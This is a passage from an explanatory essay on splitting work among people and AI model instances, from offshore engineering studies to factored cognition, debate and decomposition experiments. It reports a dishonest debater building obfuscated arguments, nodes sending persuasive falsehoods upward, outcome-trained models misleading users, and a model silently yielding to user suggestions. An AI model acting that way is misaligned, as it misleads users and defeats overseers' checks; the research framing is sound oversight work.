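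In *Integrating distributed work*, Srikanth and Puranam (2011) used surveys of 126 offshored business processes to compare ways of dealing with such gaps. Processes could perform worse when they depended heavily on work that stayed in the home country. This effect was weaker when companies divided the work into self-contained modules, communicated continually, or built common ground, which is knowledge that people share and know that they share. Even if the dose instance and the writing instance both have the information that doses in the company's files are always daily totals, the dose instance can safely leave out "per day" only if it can also count on the writing instance to have that information. Srikanth and Puranam found that common ground helped in a way distinct from both modules and communication channels, and that companies may be investing too little in it.

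Whether dividing work into modules succeeds also depends on the task. Mani, Srikanth and Bharadwaj (2014), in *Efficacy of R&D work in offshore captive centers*, surveyed 132 research and development centres in India owned by foreign multinationals. They chose company-owned centres because conflicting interests were less likely to explain any failures there. In a modular arrangement, a designer divides the work so that the parts interact only through a specified interface, which leaves people little need to talk. Modular arrangements were largely ineffective when tasks produced many unexpected problems, could not follow a written procedure or were new to the centre. Continual sharing of information worked better for unfamiliar tasks.

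Splitting a task into modules works well for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, because every step follows the same written procedure. It works much less well for a crash model for a new vehicle. At the car maker, each design's peculiarities made every task different, so the sender could not write one good set of instructions and reuse it.

### When researchers count failures

The studies above rely on observation and people's reports. Studies that use fault records have more mixed results, and one of the largest found that distance made very little difference.

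Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied Windows Vista in *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (2009). Microsoft's developers wrote Vista in 59 buildings on 21 campuses in Asia, Europe and North America. The researchers counted the failures in each of the system's thousands of program files during the six months after release. They classed a file as distributed if at least a quarter of the changes to it came from outside its owner's location. Distributed files had about 10 per cent more failures than the others, but the difference became negligible once the researchers allowed for the number of developers. The two groups of files were about equally complex, which indicates that managers had not kept the difficult parts in one place.

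Adjusting for team size could hide part of the effect if distance itself causes more people to become involved. But even without that adjustment, the difference is small, at 10 per cent. The conditions were also unusually good. Microsoft used no outside contractors for Vista, and all sites had worked with the same tools and procedures for years. Each file had an owner, and on average a single engineer made 49 per cent of the changes to it, so a developer in another country was adding to something that one person probably knew well.

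Ownership may matter more than distance. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Wilson, 2011) summarises a later paper in which the same five researchers found that failures in Windows Vista and Windows 7 were related to the top owner's share of the work on a component and to the number of developers with little expertise in it. An earlier analysis of Vista by Nagappan and others found a strong relationship between failures and how the work was spread across Microsoft's organisation chart. These are correlations, and difficult components may attract both more contributors and more failures. Still, they suggest that two developers in the same building who report to different departments may have more trouble than two on different continents who share a manager.

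Other software studies disagree about whether distance lowers quality. Bird and colleagues cite a study of 42 projects by Ramasubbu and Balan, in which more widely dispersed projects had lower quality, although good quality management greatly reduced the effect. Spinellis found little or no relationship between distance and defects in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. A Motorola project with sites in six countries had fewer defects per line of code than the industry average. Its managers' first recommendation was to use liaisons, who seem similar to the coordinators at the car maker. Their second was to give each site a complete piece of work for its entire life cycle, rather than a small task such as an afternoon's meshing.

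Drug manufacturing provides evidence on the other side. Roth, Gray and Leiblein (2011) compared 30 plants in Puerto Rico with plants on the US mainland that belonged to the same companies and made the same or similar drugs. They scored official inspection results from 1994 to 2007 with the help of four experts, and found a higher quality risk in the Puerto Rican plants. Medical Xpress' *Quality problems more likely in offshore drug plants, study finds* (2011) reports that the risk was not related to distance from headquarters or the local population's education. Gray thought the most likely remaining explanation was the difficulty of passing on knowledge across differences of language and culture, though he could not rule out something peculiar to Puerto Rico. He recommended moving experienced managers and workers between plants, because books and manuals could not convey what good quality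 control looks like in practice.

The inspectors recorded departures from good manufacturing practice, which make defects more likely, but they did not count defective pills. Gray stressed that the difference in risk to patients was small. A plant also makes a whole product, so the comparison tests whether know-how transfers well, not whether people can safely split a single task. The Vista files are closer to a test of splitting, but each file had an owner who stayed with it. None of these studies counts faults in pieces of work as small and isolated as the car maker's, so Leonardi and Bailey's observations are still the best evidence for that case.

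### From engineers to model instances

Some of the problems at the car maker had little to do with the workers being human. Engineers and model instances can both produce sound but unsuitable work when they lack information about a task's purpose, though their gaps in knowledge are likely to differ. A language model, trained on a great deal of text about vehicles, might well have flagged the second fuel door. But unless someone specified which crash test the sender had in mind, it could still have produced the needlessly fine mesh.

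Defining requirements should take work in decomposed AI systems too, for the same reason. Whoever writes the instructions has to anticipate difficulties that the component will have to handle without help. Letting the component ask questions would help, but the Indian engineers' experience suggests that the questions need to reach someone who understands the subject, not just someone who can forward them.

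Filtering can also skew ratings without any human motive. The US coordinators hid faults partly out of an old habit of selling, but an AI orchestrator that reruns bad parts and delivers only the good ones would give its user the same flattering impression. However, software can record every rejected answer with almost no effort, while the coordinators would have had to write up their repairs by hand, for managers who wanted to abolish their jobs.

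Other findings depend more on people's working lives. Model instances have no centre whose status they would work to raise, and the Mexican engineers were frustrated because they had to teach someone else while meeting their own deadlines. Routing matters less when a company can start another copy of a model whenever it needs one. Monitoring is also easier if the program can inspect unfinished work, which nobody in Mexico or the United States could do.

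Offshore engineers and model instances differ most in how they learn. Leonardi and Bailey's advice to begin with direct contact depends on the engineers remembering what their colleagues explain and needing less help next time. A model instance usually starts with only its instructions and any notes the system supplies, so the sender will have to explain the same thing again unless someone saves the explanation and gives it to the next instance, or uses it to train the model.

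## How is factored cognition meant to let someone vouch for the whole?

The car maker's US centre relied on coordinators to compare each returned model with what the sender had wanted. Proponents of factored cognition hope to do without such coordinators. They accept that nobody will see the whole task, and they try to arrange the parts so that a person can still trust the result.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. (Ought is a research organisation that looked for ways to use machine learning for deliberation.) Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough time to look up facts and do calculations, but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose you can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you get their answers immediately. If each copy has 100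 assistants too, then 10,101 people are working on your question. Together they can spend about 2,500 hours on it, more than most people work in a year, though each spends at most 15 minutes.

### A person who consults copies of themselves

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took this to its limit in 2016 with a scheme he called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered HCH as a precise way to specify what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for.

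Nobody could build an endless tree of people, and the definition has gaps even as an ideal. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, so do all his copies, and no question gets answered. The tree works only if he answers simple questions himself and splits harder ones into smaller ones. If chains of questions can go on forever, more than one machine may fit the definition. For example, a machine that always gave the same persuasive falsehood would fit if everyone who read it repeated it. Christiano also saw a tension between safety and ability, because a Hugh who ignores answers he can't follow is harder to mislead but gets less out of the tree.

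### Training a model to imitate the tree

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a model to approximate such a tree. The method is meant for tasks such as choosing a public transport system, where people judge proposals badly and have to wait ten years to see how one turned out.

Their method, iterated amplification, starts with a person, H, and an untrained model, X. H receives a question, puts several subquestions to copies of X, and uses the replies to answer the original one. The researchers then train X to give H's final answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved X. At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. Once X has learned to copy those answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer. If all goes well, X ends up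 approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. To save H's time, the researchers also train a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in the role of H. In one problem, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new place, and the task is to find where an item will be after, say, 40 applications of the rule. The program splits this into 20 applications followed by 20 more. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of answers, whereas the program had to supply only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question. However, these problems have obvious splits, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real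 tasks.

Training discards the tree, which is a problem for accountability. X may reach its answers in a completely different way from H, perhaps with rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage because solving pieces separately can be very inefficient. But an investigator could read the questions and answers left by a tree of people, while X leaves only its final answer. H could ask X new subquestions, though X would be answering those too.

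### Supervising the process instead of the outcome

Ought (2022) distinguishes supervising outcomes, where developers adjust a system according to how well its final results score, from supervising the process, where they judge whether each step was the right thing to do. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help them can likewise decide which benefits matter, search for studies, discard the badly designed ones and summarise the rest, then trust the summary because each step makes sense.

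Ought gives two reasons to supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. Process supervision can work where nobody will know the outcome for decades, and it gives the system no outcome measure to game. If a model is rewarded for user satisfaction, for example, misleading users may be easier than helping them.

Outcome training can also undo a sensible decomposition. If developers adjust all the components together to raise one overall score, the components gradually lose their separate meanings. MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a component that resembles a model of the world, in that it takes a position and a move and returns the next position. Because its developers trained every component jointly, what this one returns need not correspond to anything a player would recognise. After enough joint training, a component no longer has instructions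 that a local check could use.

Most systems fall somewhere between the two. Ought's example is WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web. Its developers split the work into sensible steps but let the system learn whichever searches led to highly rated answers. David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed a training method called MONA in an interview (Filan, 2025). An overseer rewards each step according to how useful it looks in advance, and the model gets no credit for what the step later leads to. This removes the incentive to set up a trick over several steps.

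A reader who replied to Ought thought that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent on specifying the desired outcome. This is probably right for the medicine leaflet, because comparing the finished text with the label takes less work than inspecting every instance. But the comparison requires a label, and nobody has the equivalent for a transport system that doesn't exist yet.

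### One question, seven nodes

Christiano and colleagues sketch how a tree might compare two designs for a transport system. Here is a much smaller version with invented figures. A city asks whether to build a tram or a busway (a road for buses only). Each node in the tree is a copy of the same planner.

| Node | What it sees | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The city's question and the answers from the two nodes below | Build the busway |
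| Passengers | "Which design will serve passengers better?" and three figures | Both will carry everyone, so neither is better |
| Costs | "Which design will cost less over 30 years?" and two sets of figures | The busway, by £100 million |
| Trips (leaf) | "How many trips a day do people make on this route?" and a council report | 40,000 |
| Capacity (leaf) | "How many trips a day can each design carry?" and the specifications | Tram 60,000; busway 45,000 |
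| Construction (leaf) | "What will each design cost to build?" and the builders' estimates | Tram £900 million; busway £500 million |
| Running costs (leaf) | "What will each design cost to run?" and the operators' estimates | Tram £20 million a year; busway £30 million |

The costs node adds 30 years of running costs to the construction cost and gets £1,500 million for the tram and £1,400 million for the busway. The root receives the findings that the designs are equally good for passengers and that the busway is cheaper. It recommends the busway without ever receiving the figure of 45,000.

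### From the leaves to the root

Suppose every leaf's answer is correct, and every other node's answer is correct *whenever its sub-answers are correct*. Then the answers at the passengers and costs nodes are correct, because those nodes rely only on leaves. The root relies only on those two nodes, so its answer is correct too. By induction, the same reasoning works upward from the leaves, one level at a time, in a tree of any finite depth.

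If the argument applies, the planner at the root can vouch for the busway without reading the council report. She checks her own step, and each of her copies has done the same. The logic is sound, so everything depends on whether a real tree meets the conditions. In practice that requires five things:

1. *Splitting:* people or models can break the task into parts that are small enough for one node.
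2. *Handoffs:* each answer carries everything that matters to the nodes above.
3. *Local judgement:* someone who sees only one step can tell whether it is right.
4. *Errors:* mistakes are rare, or other nodes catch them.
5. *Behaviour:* if every node is honest and tries to help, the tree as a whole will be honest and helpful too.

### Can people split hard problems?

Some critics think ordinary working life has already refuted the premise that intellectual work can be split up. In their experience, companies with more than a dozen or so employees divide it badly, and Ought's early experiments with programming puzzles gave these critics some support. One engineer recalled that ten people on his teams could design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and ended up with much the same understanding of the project. The best fix for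 a problem with a laser, for example, was sometimes to change the algorithm. He thought 100 people with a tenth of the time each would have got nowhere. Another critic argues that a business owner who knows contract law will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, even though people have had centuries and plenty of money to solve that problem.

Defenders reply that groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't, often because people work on different parts. Christiano and colleagues add that copies of a model are easier to coordinate than employees, because they have no office politics and can work one after another. The arrangement doesn't have to be efficient either, since the model can learn from ten copies that do even slightly better than one. Developers also need to work out a good procedure only once for every copy to use it, whereas a company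 has to train each new employee.

The critics answer that most bureaucrats are already trying to help, and that coordination is hard even when everyone wants the same thing. They accept that production lines divide work well, but argue that a general method has to break every subproblem into small pieces, and a single one that can't be broken up can spoil the result. Some skills may never be divisible. For example, a scientist's feel for a theory may depend on holding all of it in mind at once, in which case no series of small questions will extract it.

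The defenders seem right that splitting a task often helps. But an improvement over one copy is enough for iterated amplification, while the induction works only if the answer is correct. A team that does 10 per cent better than one copy can be useful for training that copy and still be wrong too often for anyone to vouch for its work.

### The report that leaves the room

Suppose the next paragraph of the council's report mentions a hospital that will open on the route in five years and add 10,000 trips a day. The leaf that read the report had to say how many trips people make now, so it answered "40,000" and finished. Demand will reach 50,000, which the tram could carry but the busway could not.

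Another objection to factored cognition is that a node can't contribute after it submits its report. In a meeting, you might sit quietly for an hour until somebody proposes an idea you tried last week, and then speak up. In a tree, if the discussion later turns to something only one node had read about, that node is no longer there to bring it up.

The hospital example also shows that the induction fails if true sub-answers don't guarantee a true answer. All three figures that reached the passengers node were correct, and its conclusion followed from them, since 40,000 is less than either capacity. But the conclusion was false because the question was about future passengers. A checker who asks only whether an answer follows from its sub-answers would approve this step, so that check is weaker than the one the induction needs.

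Christiano described a stronger version of HCH that reduces the problem by letting nodes pass along pointers to earlier questions and answers, so the passengers node could go back to the leaf and ask what else the report contained. A good planner would also ask about future demand from the start. These remedies help when somebody suspects that something is missing, but they help less when nobody thought to ask about the important fact, as with the truck's extra fuel door.

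Longer answers would carry more information, but splitting a task saves effort largely because a short answer can replace a lot of work. A chess player who spends an hour studying a possible move may need to tell a teammate only that it is terrible. If every leaf sent up everything it had read, the root would have to understand the whole council report in 15 minutes.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

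Even when every step is visible, people may not be able to tell which one is wrong. Researchers found this problem while studying debate, a related scheme in which two AI models argue for different answers and a person judges. One debater breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other challenges one of them as false. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check. The judge sees only a tiny part of the argument and relies on the second debater to find the flaw.

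In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what they called obfuscated arguments. These are wrong arguments with so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the faulty one.

Suppose, for example, that a 600-digit number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime, but no known method could find its two factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor between 2 and its square root. It splits that range into 1,000 blocks and claims that each block contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can only pick a block at random. It has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right one, so the judge will almost certainly see it challenge a true claim and lose.

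The same thing could happen in a tree of copies. A node might have good reason to think an answer is wrong but have no particular sub-answer to send back. So someone with access to all the records can't always explain a failure.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025 called prover-estimator debate. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability instead of having to identify the false one. The prover must then challenge one of the probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the large-number example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 blocks a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor. If we treat the blocks as independent, the chance that none contains a factor is only about 37 per cent, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. To defend the argument,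 the prover would have to show where the estimates are wrong, which it can't do without roughly locating the factor.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this kind of debate without much more computing power than its opponent. The main assumption is that a true claim has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. The argument from 1,000 blocks is unstable, because a doubt of 0.1 per cent about each block is enough to undermine its conclusion. It would be unstable even if the number really were prime, so an honest prover would have to find a different proof. Nobody yet knows how many claims about policy or science have stable arguments. Their proof also uses human judgement of the smallest claims as the standard of correctness, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that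 the judge shares.

### Errors that every copy makes

The induction also doesn't cover a tree in which one leaf is wrong. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level, because a correct answer at one level depended on several correct answers at the level below. Their program could detect some failures, returning a question mark when sub-answers contradicted each other or didn't settle the question.

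Voting doesn't help much when the voters share a mistake, and HCH is an extreme case because every node is the same person. Defenders like that the copies have no rival interests, but if a planner forgets about future demand, every copy of her will too, including the ones who check her work.

Some critics also worry that a very large tree would favour persuasive errors. A node near the bottom might ignore its question and instead send up a compelling but false argument, saying that the person at the top urgently needs to hear it. If each node passes up whatever it finds most convincing, the answers that reach the root will be the most convincing of an enormous number, but not necessarily true. This could happen even if every node meant well. Regular experiments would help to weed out such answers, but nobody can run them for many of the questions that proponents care about.

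### Do good parts make a good whole?

One critic argues that understanding the pieces of a system and their connections doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. In the critic's example, someone can understand how a transistor works, how transistors make up a computer, and how to program that computer to train a neural network, and still have little idea what is going on inside the trained network. The same problem applies to safety, since an overseer could watch every logic gate in a computer and find nothing suspicious while the computer ran a malicious program.

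A defender replied that people can choose to assemble understandable pieces into an understandable system, though nobody claims the guarantee is automatic. The defender's examples were chip factories and the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. On this view, this is an engineering problem, and the real danger is that equally powerful systems nobody understands may be much easier to build. Others doubted that we understand such large systems well enough to guarantee their safety.

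The examples show that good interfaces can keep very large systems working. They are weaker evidence for factored cognition, because a factory or a kernel has senior engineers who understand its overall design and can investigate across component boundaries. Proponents of factored cognition need the system to stay trustworthy even when no node understands the whole.

Christiano considered an unusual way that good parts might produce a bad whole. People in HCH could follow instructions they don't understand and together carry out a program with aims of its own, as the logic gates do. He suggested that a property he calls universality would prevent this. Roughly, a tree is universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation, including those that run inside it. If part of a universal tree planned to trick the rest, the tree would have the information needed to recognise the trick.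 But this doesn't show how to build such a tree.

Factored cognition also needs a source of well-behaved parts. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* separates two foundations of Christiano's programme: the intuition that it should be possible to build agents that do only what their supervisors would want, and iterated amplification as a possible way to build them. One critic doubts that good behaviour would persist through repeated rounds of amplification, because each round gives the model more power, and a model that behaves well as a spam filter won't necessarily behave well when it is more powerful.

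### Who answers for the busway?

The planner at the root must answer to the city and can reject the recommendation. But she sees only a question and two short answers, so she can explain the last step and none of the others. In HCH, every other node is a copy of her, so she can honestly say that she would have asked the same questions and believed the same replies, but she learns nothing about the hospital from this.

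Who should answer for the omission therefore depends largely on who designed the split. A developer may have written it in advance as what Ought calls a recipe, a program that describes how to break down a task. That developer could have included a question about future demand and should answer for leaving it out. But Ought expects systems to scale better if they split tasks as they go along. The omission would then occur at the passengers node, one of perhaps thousands, and no person would have chosen its questions. After iterated amplification, there is no passengers node to examine, only a trained model and the developers' decisions about how to train it. Those decisions include which questions to train it on, a choice that Christiano and colleagues assign to the system's designer.

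The induction lets the root vouch for the answer only if the five premises hold, and she can't test them from her position. The people who design the tree and decide to use it for transport planning can test them, for example by running the tree on old projects whose results are known and checking whether it would have missed a hospital. If this testing is their job, they are accountable for whether the tree suits this kind of question, and the root is accountable for accepting this particular answer. If it is nobody's job, the city gets a busway that is too small, and any accountability for it is only nominal.

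## What did experiments with factored work find?

The induction argument for factored cognition depends on whether a group can finish a task when each member has only a few minutes for it, and whether someone who sees a single step can tell if it is sound. Researchers began testing these conditions with human volunteers in 2018 and later used language models.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

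In late 2018, Ben Goldhaber led an experiment in which 103 programmers solved problems in relay. He and Owain Evans describe it in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematical insight and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor for a player who was new to the problem. Unlike a node in Christiano's tree, every player could look at the original problem and all the earlier work, limited only by the ten minutes they had.

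The players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. That is 12 hours per solved problem, whereas the organisers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. This comparison is unfair to the relay because many chains stopped before a lone programmer would have finished. The average problem received only 72 minutes of work, and 15 of the 40 had chains of five people or fewer. Nobody measured how long one person would take to solve the same problems. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

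The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. One line of their program gave a digit the wrong starting value, and the error was still there when the last player finished. A player would probably have needed to understand both the problem and the program to find it, and the ten minutes each player had was too short for that.

One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole turn. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that required no understanding of the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes and writing out next steps, much as the car maker's Mexican engineers spent hours explaining tasks they could have done themselves.

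Goldhaber later said that the experiment didn't settle much about factored cognition, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the failures. Players in the relay could also check their final answer on the website, an advantage that most divided work lacks. One chain's answer was off by about one part in a hundred million, and without the website a player would have had little reason to doubt it.

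### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought then turned from splitting a task to splitting the evaluation of finished work. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), experts read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. They chose claims they considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, and built an argument for each claim, including the ones they thought likely to be false. Other experts, who had also read the review, picked quotations to undermine the argument. Judges then estimated how likely one step of the argument was to hold, without seeing the review or the other steps.

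The researchers varied the depth of the argument. They accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| Depth | What a judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | The claim, with quotations for and against it | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | Either the claim with its subclaims, or one subclaim with its quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

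Someone who rejected every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time, so the result at depth 0 is close to worthless. The researchers wanted this, because it shows that judges couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge. At depth 2, 10 of the 11 accepted claims were true. Ought cared most about keeping false claims out, and the method did well by that standard, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

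The figures also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the pass mark for each depth after seeing the results. About seven people judged each step, and they disagreed widely. For depth 2, the researchers took roughly the lowest rating for each step and failed the step if that rating was below 23 per cent, so one very sceptical judge could in effect veto an argument. Under a more ordinary rule, which required three quarters of the judges to rate a step above 50 per cent, accuracy fell to just under 60 per cent and nine false claims got through. The experiment also does not establish whether depth 2 is better than depth 1.

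One of those nine was the claim that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had reached the world although China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

1. The reviewer stresses the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer stresses its criticism of Chinese communism.
3. The reviewer describes the politically charged reaction to it.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

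The reviewer was excited about the film's *artistic* treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connects that excitement to the politics. The argument still looks sound, and the judges didn't notice the gap. The opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed them only to quote the review, not to explain what the argument was missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed. Ought proposed letting the opposing expert write explanations, but hadn't yet tried it.

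Some evidence was also too spread out to pass on. Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations supporting it described "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Hints of the adults' real age were scattered through a review of up to 5,000 characters, and the opposing expert had only about 200 characters for a rebuttal. True claims were hard to support for the same reason. A critic can spend two paragraphs showing that a film is good without writing one sentence that would convince a judge on its own.

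The method did catch some bad arguments. Nine of the 25 arguments for false claims had a step that at least a quarter of its judges rated below 25 per cent, compared with one of the 24 arguments for true claims.

### Summaries of summaries

The next large experiment used a language model for most of the work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued level by level until one summary covered the whole book. It also received earlier summaries from the same level to help it follow the story.

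Labellers trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two that it had written. They judged each summary only against the text that the model had received for that step. Above the lowest level, this text consisted of other summaries, mostly by earlier versions of the model. If those summaries were wrong, a labeller who approved a faithful summary of them was still following instructions. But the method saved a lot of time. Labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

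Wu and colleagues then evaluated the model's summaries of whole books. They took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had not seen in training, and had two people read each one. The readers wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5. On average, that model's summaries were significantly worse than the readers' own.

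Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for any of the steps. Wu and colleagues expected this, because errors from every level end up in the final summary, while the rating for a step covers only the errors that step adds. A manager who saw only the ratings for the steps would have thought the book summaries were better than they were.

Some faults began at the lowest level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only that passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Other faults arose because each summary had to leave things out. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and a character's growing resentment may show only in details that are each too minor to keep. Readers complained most often that the model confused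 characters. They also found that it missed the point of many books, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether telling the model what the summary was for would help the lower levels keep the right details. They gave the model a question about the book and repeated it at every step. In a sample of 100 questions, the final text answered 29 correctly, compared with 10 when the model had summarised without the question. The researchers marked these answers themselves, so the figures are rough, but the difference is large. However, the model had to process the entire book again for each new question.

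The checks also became less reliable higher up. Labellers agreed less about which new summary was better when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues suggest letting labellers look at the original book in such cases, but decided against it because the model couldn't have read so much text and because it would have complicated the system and the labellers' job.

The tree of summaries does make some errors easy to trace. Anyone who doubts the marriage proposal can follow it down to Jane Austen's original passage. The missing presidency is harder to trace, because only someone who already knows that it belongs in the summary would look for the level where it disappeared.

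Many current models can read a whole novel at once, so developers no longer need this method for most books. The experiment is still useful because it compares ratings of the steps with ratings of the whole by people who knew the source.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

The reasoning a language model writes before it answers may have little to do with how it reached the answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting the question would make this reasoning more faithful, by which they mean that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

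The researchers compared three ways for an early version of Anthropic's Claude to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In *chain of thought*, the model reasoned step by step in a single response. In the second method, it wrote subquestions and answered them, also in a single response. In *factored decomposition*, separate instances each answered one subquestion without seeing the original question or the rest of the reasoning. For example, to find out whether one band formed before another, one instance would say when the first band formed and another would say when the second did. The model then answered the original question using the list of subquestions and answers.

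| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after a mistake was added to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The second row shows how much the model relied on what it had written. The researchers put a mistake into one step, had the model redo the later steps, and checked whether the final answer changed. With chain of thought, the answer usually stayed the same, which suggests that the model was partly ignoring its own reasoning. The answer changed more than three times as often with separate contexts.

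The third row is from a test for influences that the model doesn't disclose, in which the user added a remark that a particular wrong answer was probably right. The model often gave in, but its written reasoning never mentioned the remark. Separate contexts gave more protection because the instances that answered the subquestions couldn't see the remark. The protection was incomplete because the instance that combined the answers still could. The three methods barely differed in another test, where the right answer to every worked example was "A".

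Using separate contexts therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points compared with chain of thought. Accuracy was still higher than when the model answered directly without written reasoning, which gave the right answer 79.7 per cent of the time when the model had examples to follow. Part of the loss may come from handoffs. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense on its own, got no answer, and then repeated the question.

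A record that the answer depends on is more useful to someone who has to explain the answer than one that the model partly ignored. But the same dependence means that one wrong subanswer can spoil the result. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was limited to one model and four sets of questions, and that they couldn't observe the model's actual reasoning to compare it with the written version. No one tested whether people could find errors more easily in the factored record.

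Researchers have since begun to study how well people check a model's steps. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) analysed how 125 students reviewed solutions to school maths problems, some with inserted errors, in four formats. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), participants judged whether a model's answer was right and, if not, commented on the step where they thought it went wrong. Designs like these are better for testing whether people catch an error in a particular step than whether they notice a missing step, which Ought's judges failed to do.

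### People who answer only the doubtful parts

One experiment gave people the subtasks that an AI model was least sure about. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and AI together could do better than either alone. They recruited more than 420 members of the public and compared them with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

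In the condition they call subtask delegation, the model split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 80 per cent, roughly a fifth of the total. The model then combined everything into a final answer. The researchers tried this only on questions where the model had little confidence in its overall answer. The table shows the number of correct answers on the 122 questions in the comparison, counting the majority answer where several people responded.

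| Type of question | Questions | People alone | People given subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts by searching | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Understanding long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Detecting deception by an AI | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

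Overall, delegation did worse than having people work alone on the whole question. It did better on three types of question, but by only two, four and two correct answers, so the gains could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to questions that divide into independent parts.

For the 17 deception questions, participants read a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and had to decide whether the assistant was behaving deceptively. People who read the whole conversation got nine right, and delegation got none right. The paper's introduction describes this as a gain of zero points, which makes the result sound harmless. The model had split up the topic of the conversation. If the assistant gave gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening, and none involved checking whether the assistant was being deceptive. Random guesses between yes and no would probably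 have got some answers right, so the final answers may often have failed to address the question.

This experiment tested one way to split questions, with one small model and participants who weren't experts. A better prompt might have kept the original question in view, and Xu and colleagues recommend trying one. They also leave unclear whether participants saw the model's proposed answers. They write that participants did when describing the method, but that participants worked without those answers when discussing the results. The difference matters because people tend to defer to a model. In another condition, participants saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question. Their accuracy rose by 17 points where the model was right but by only 5 points where it was wrong, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

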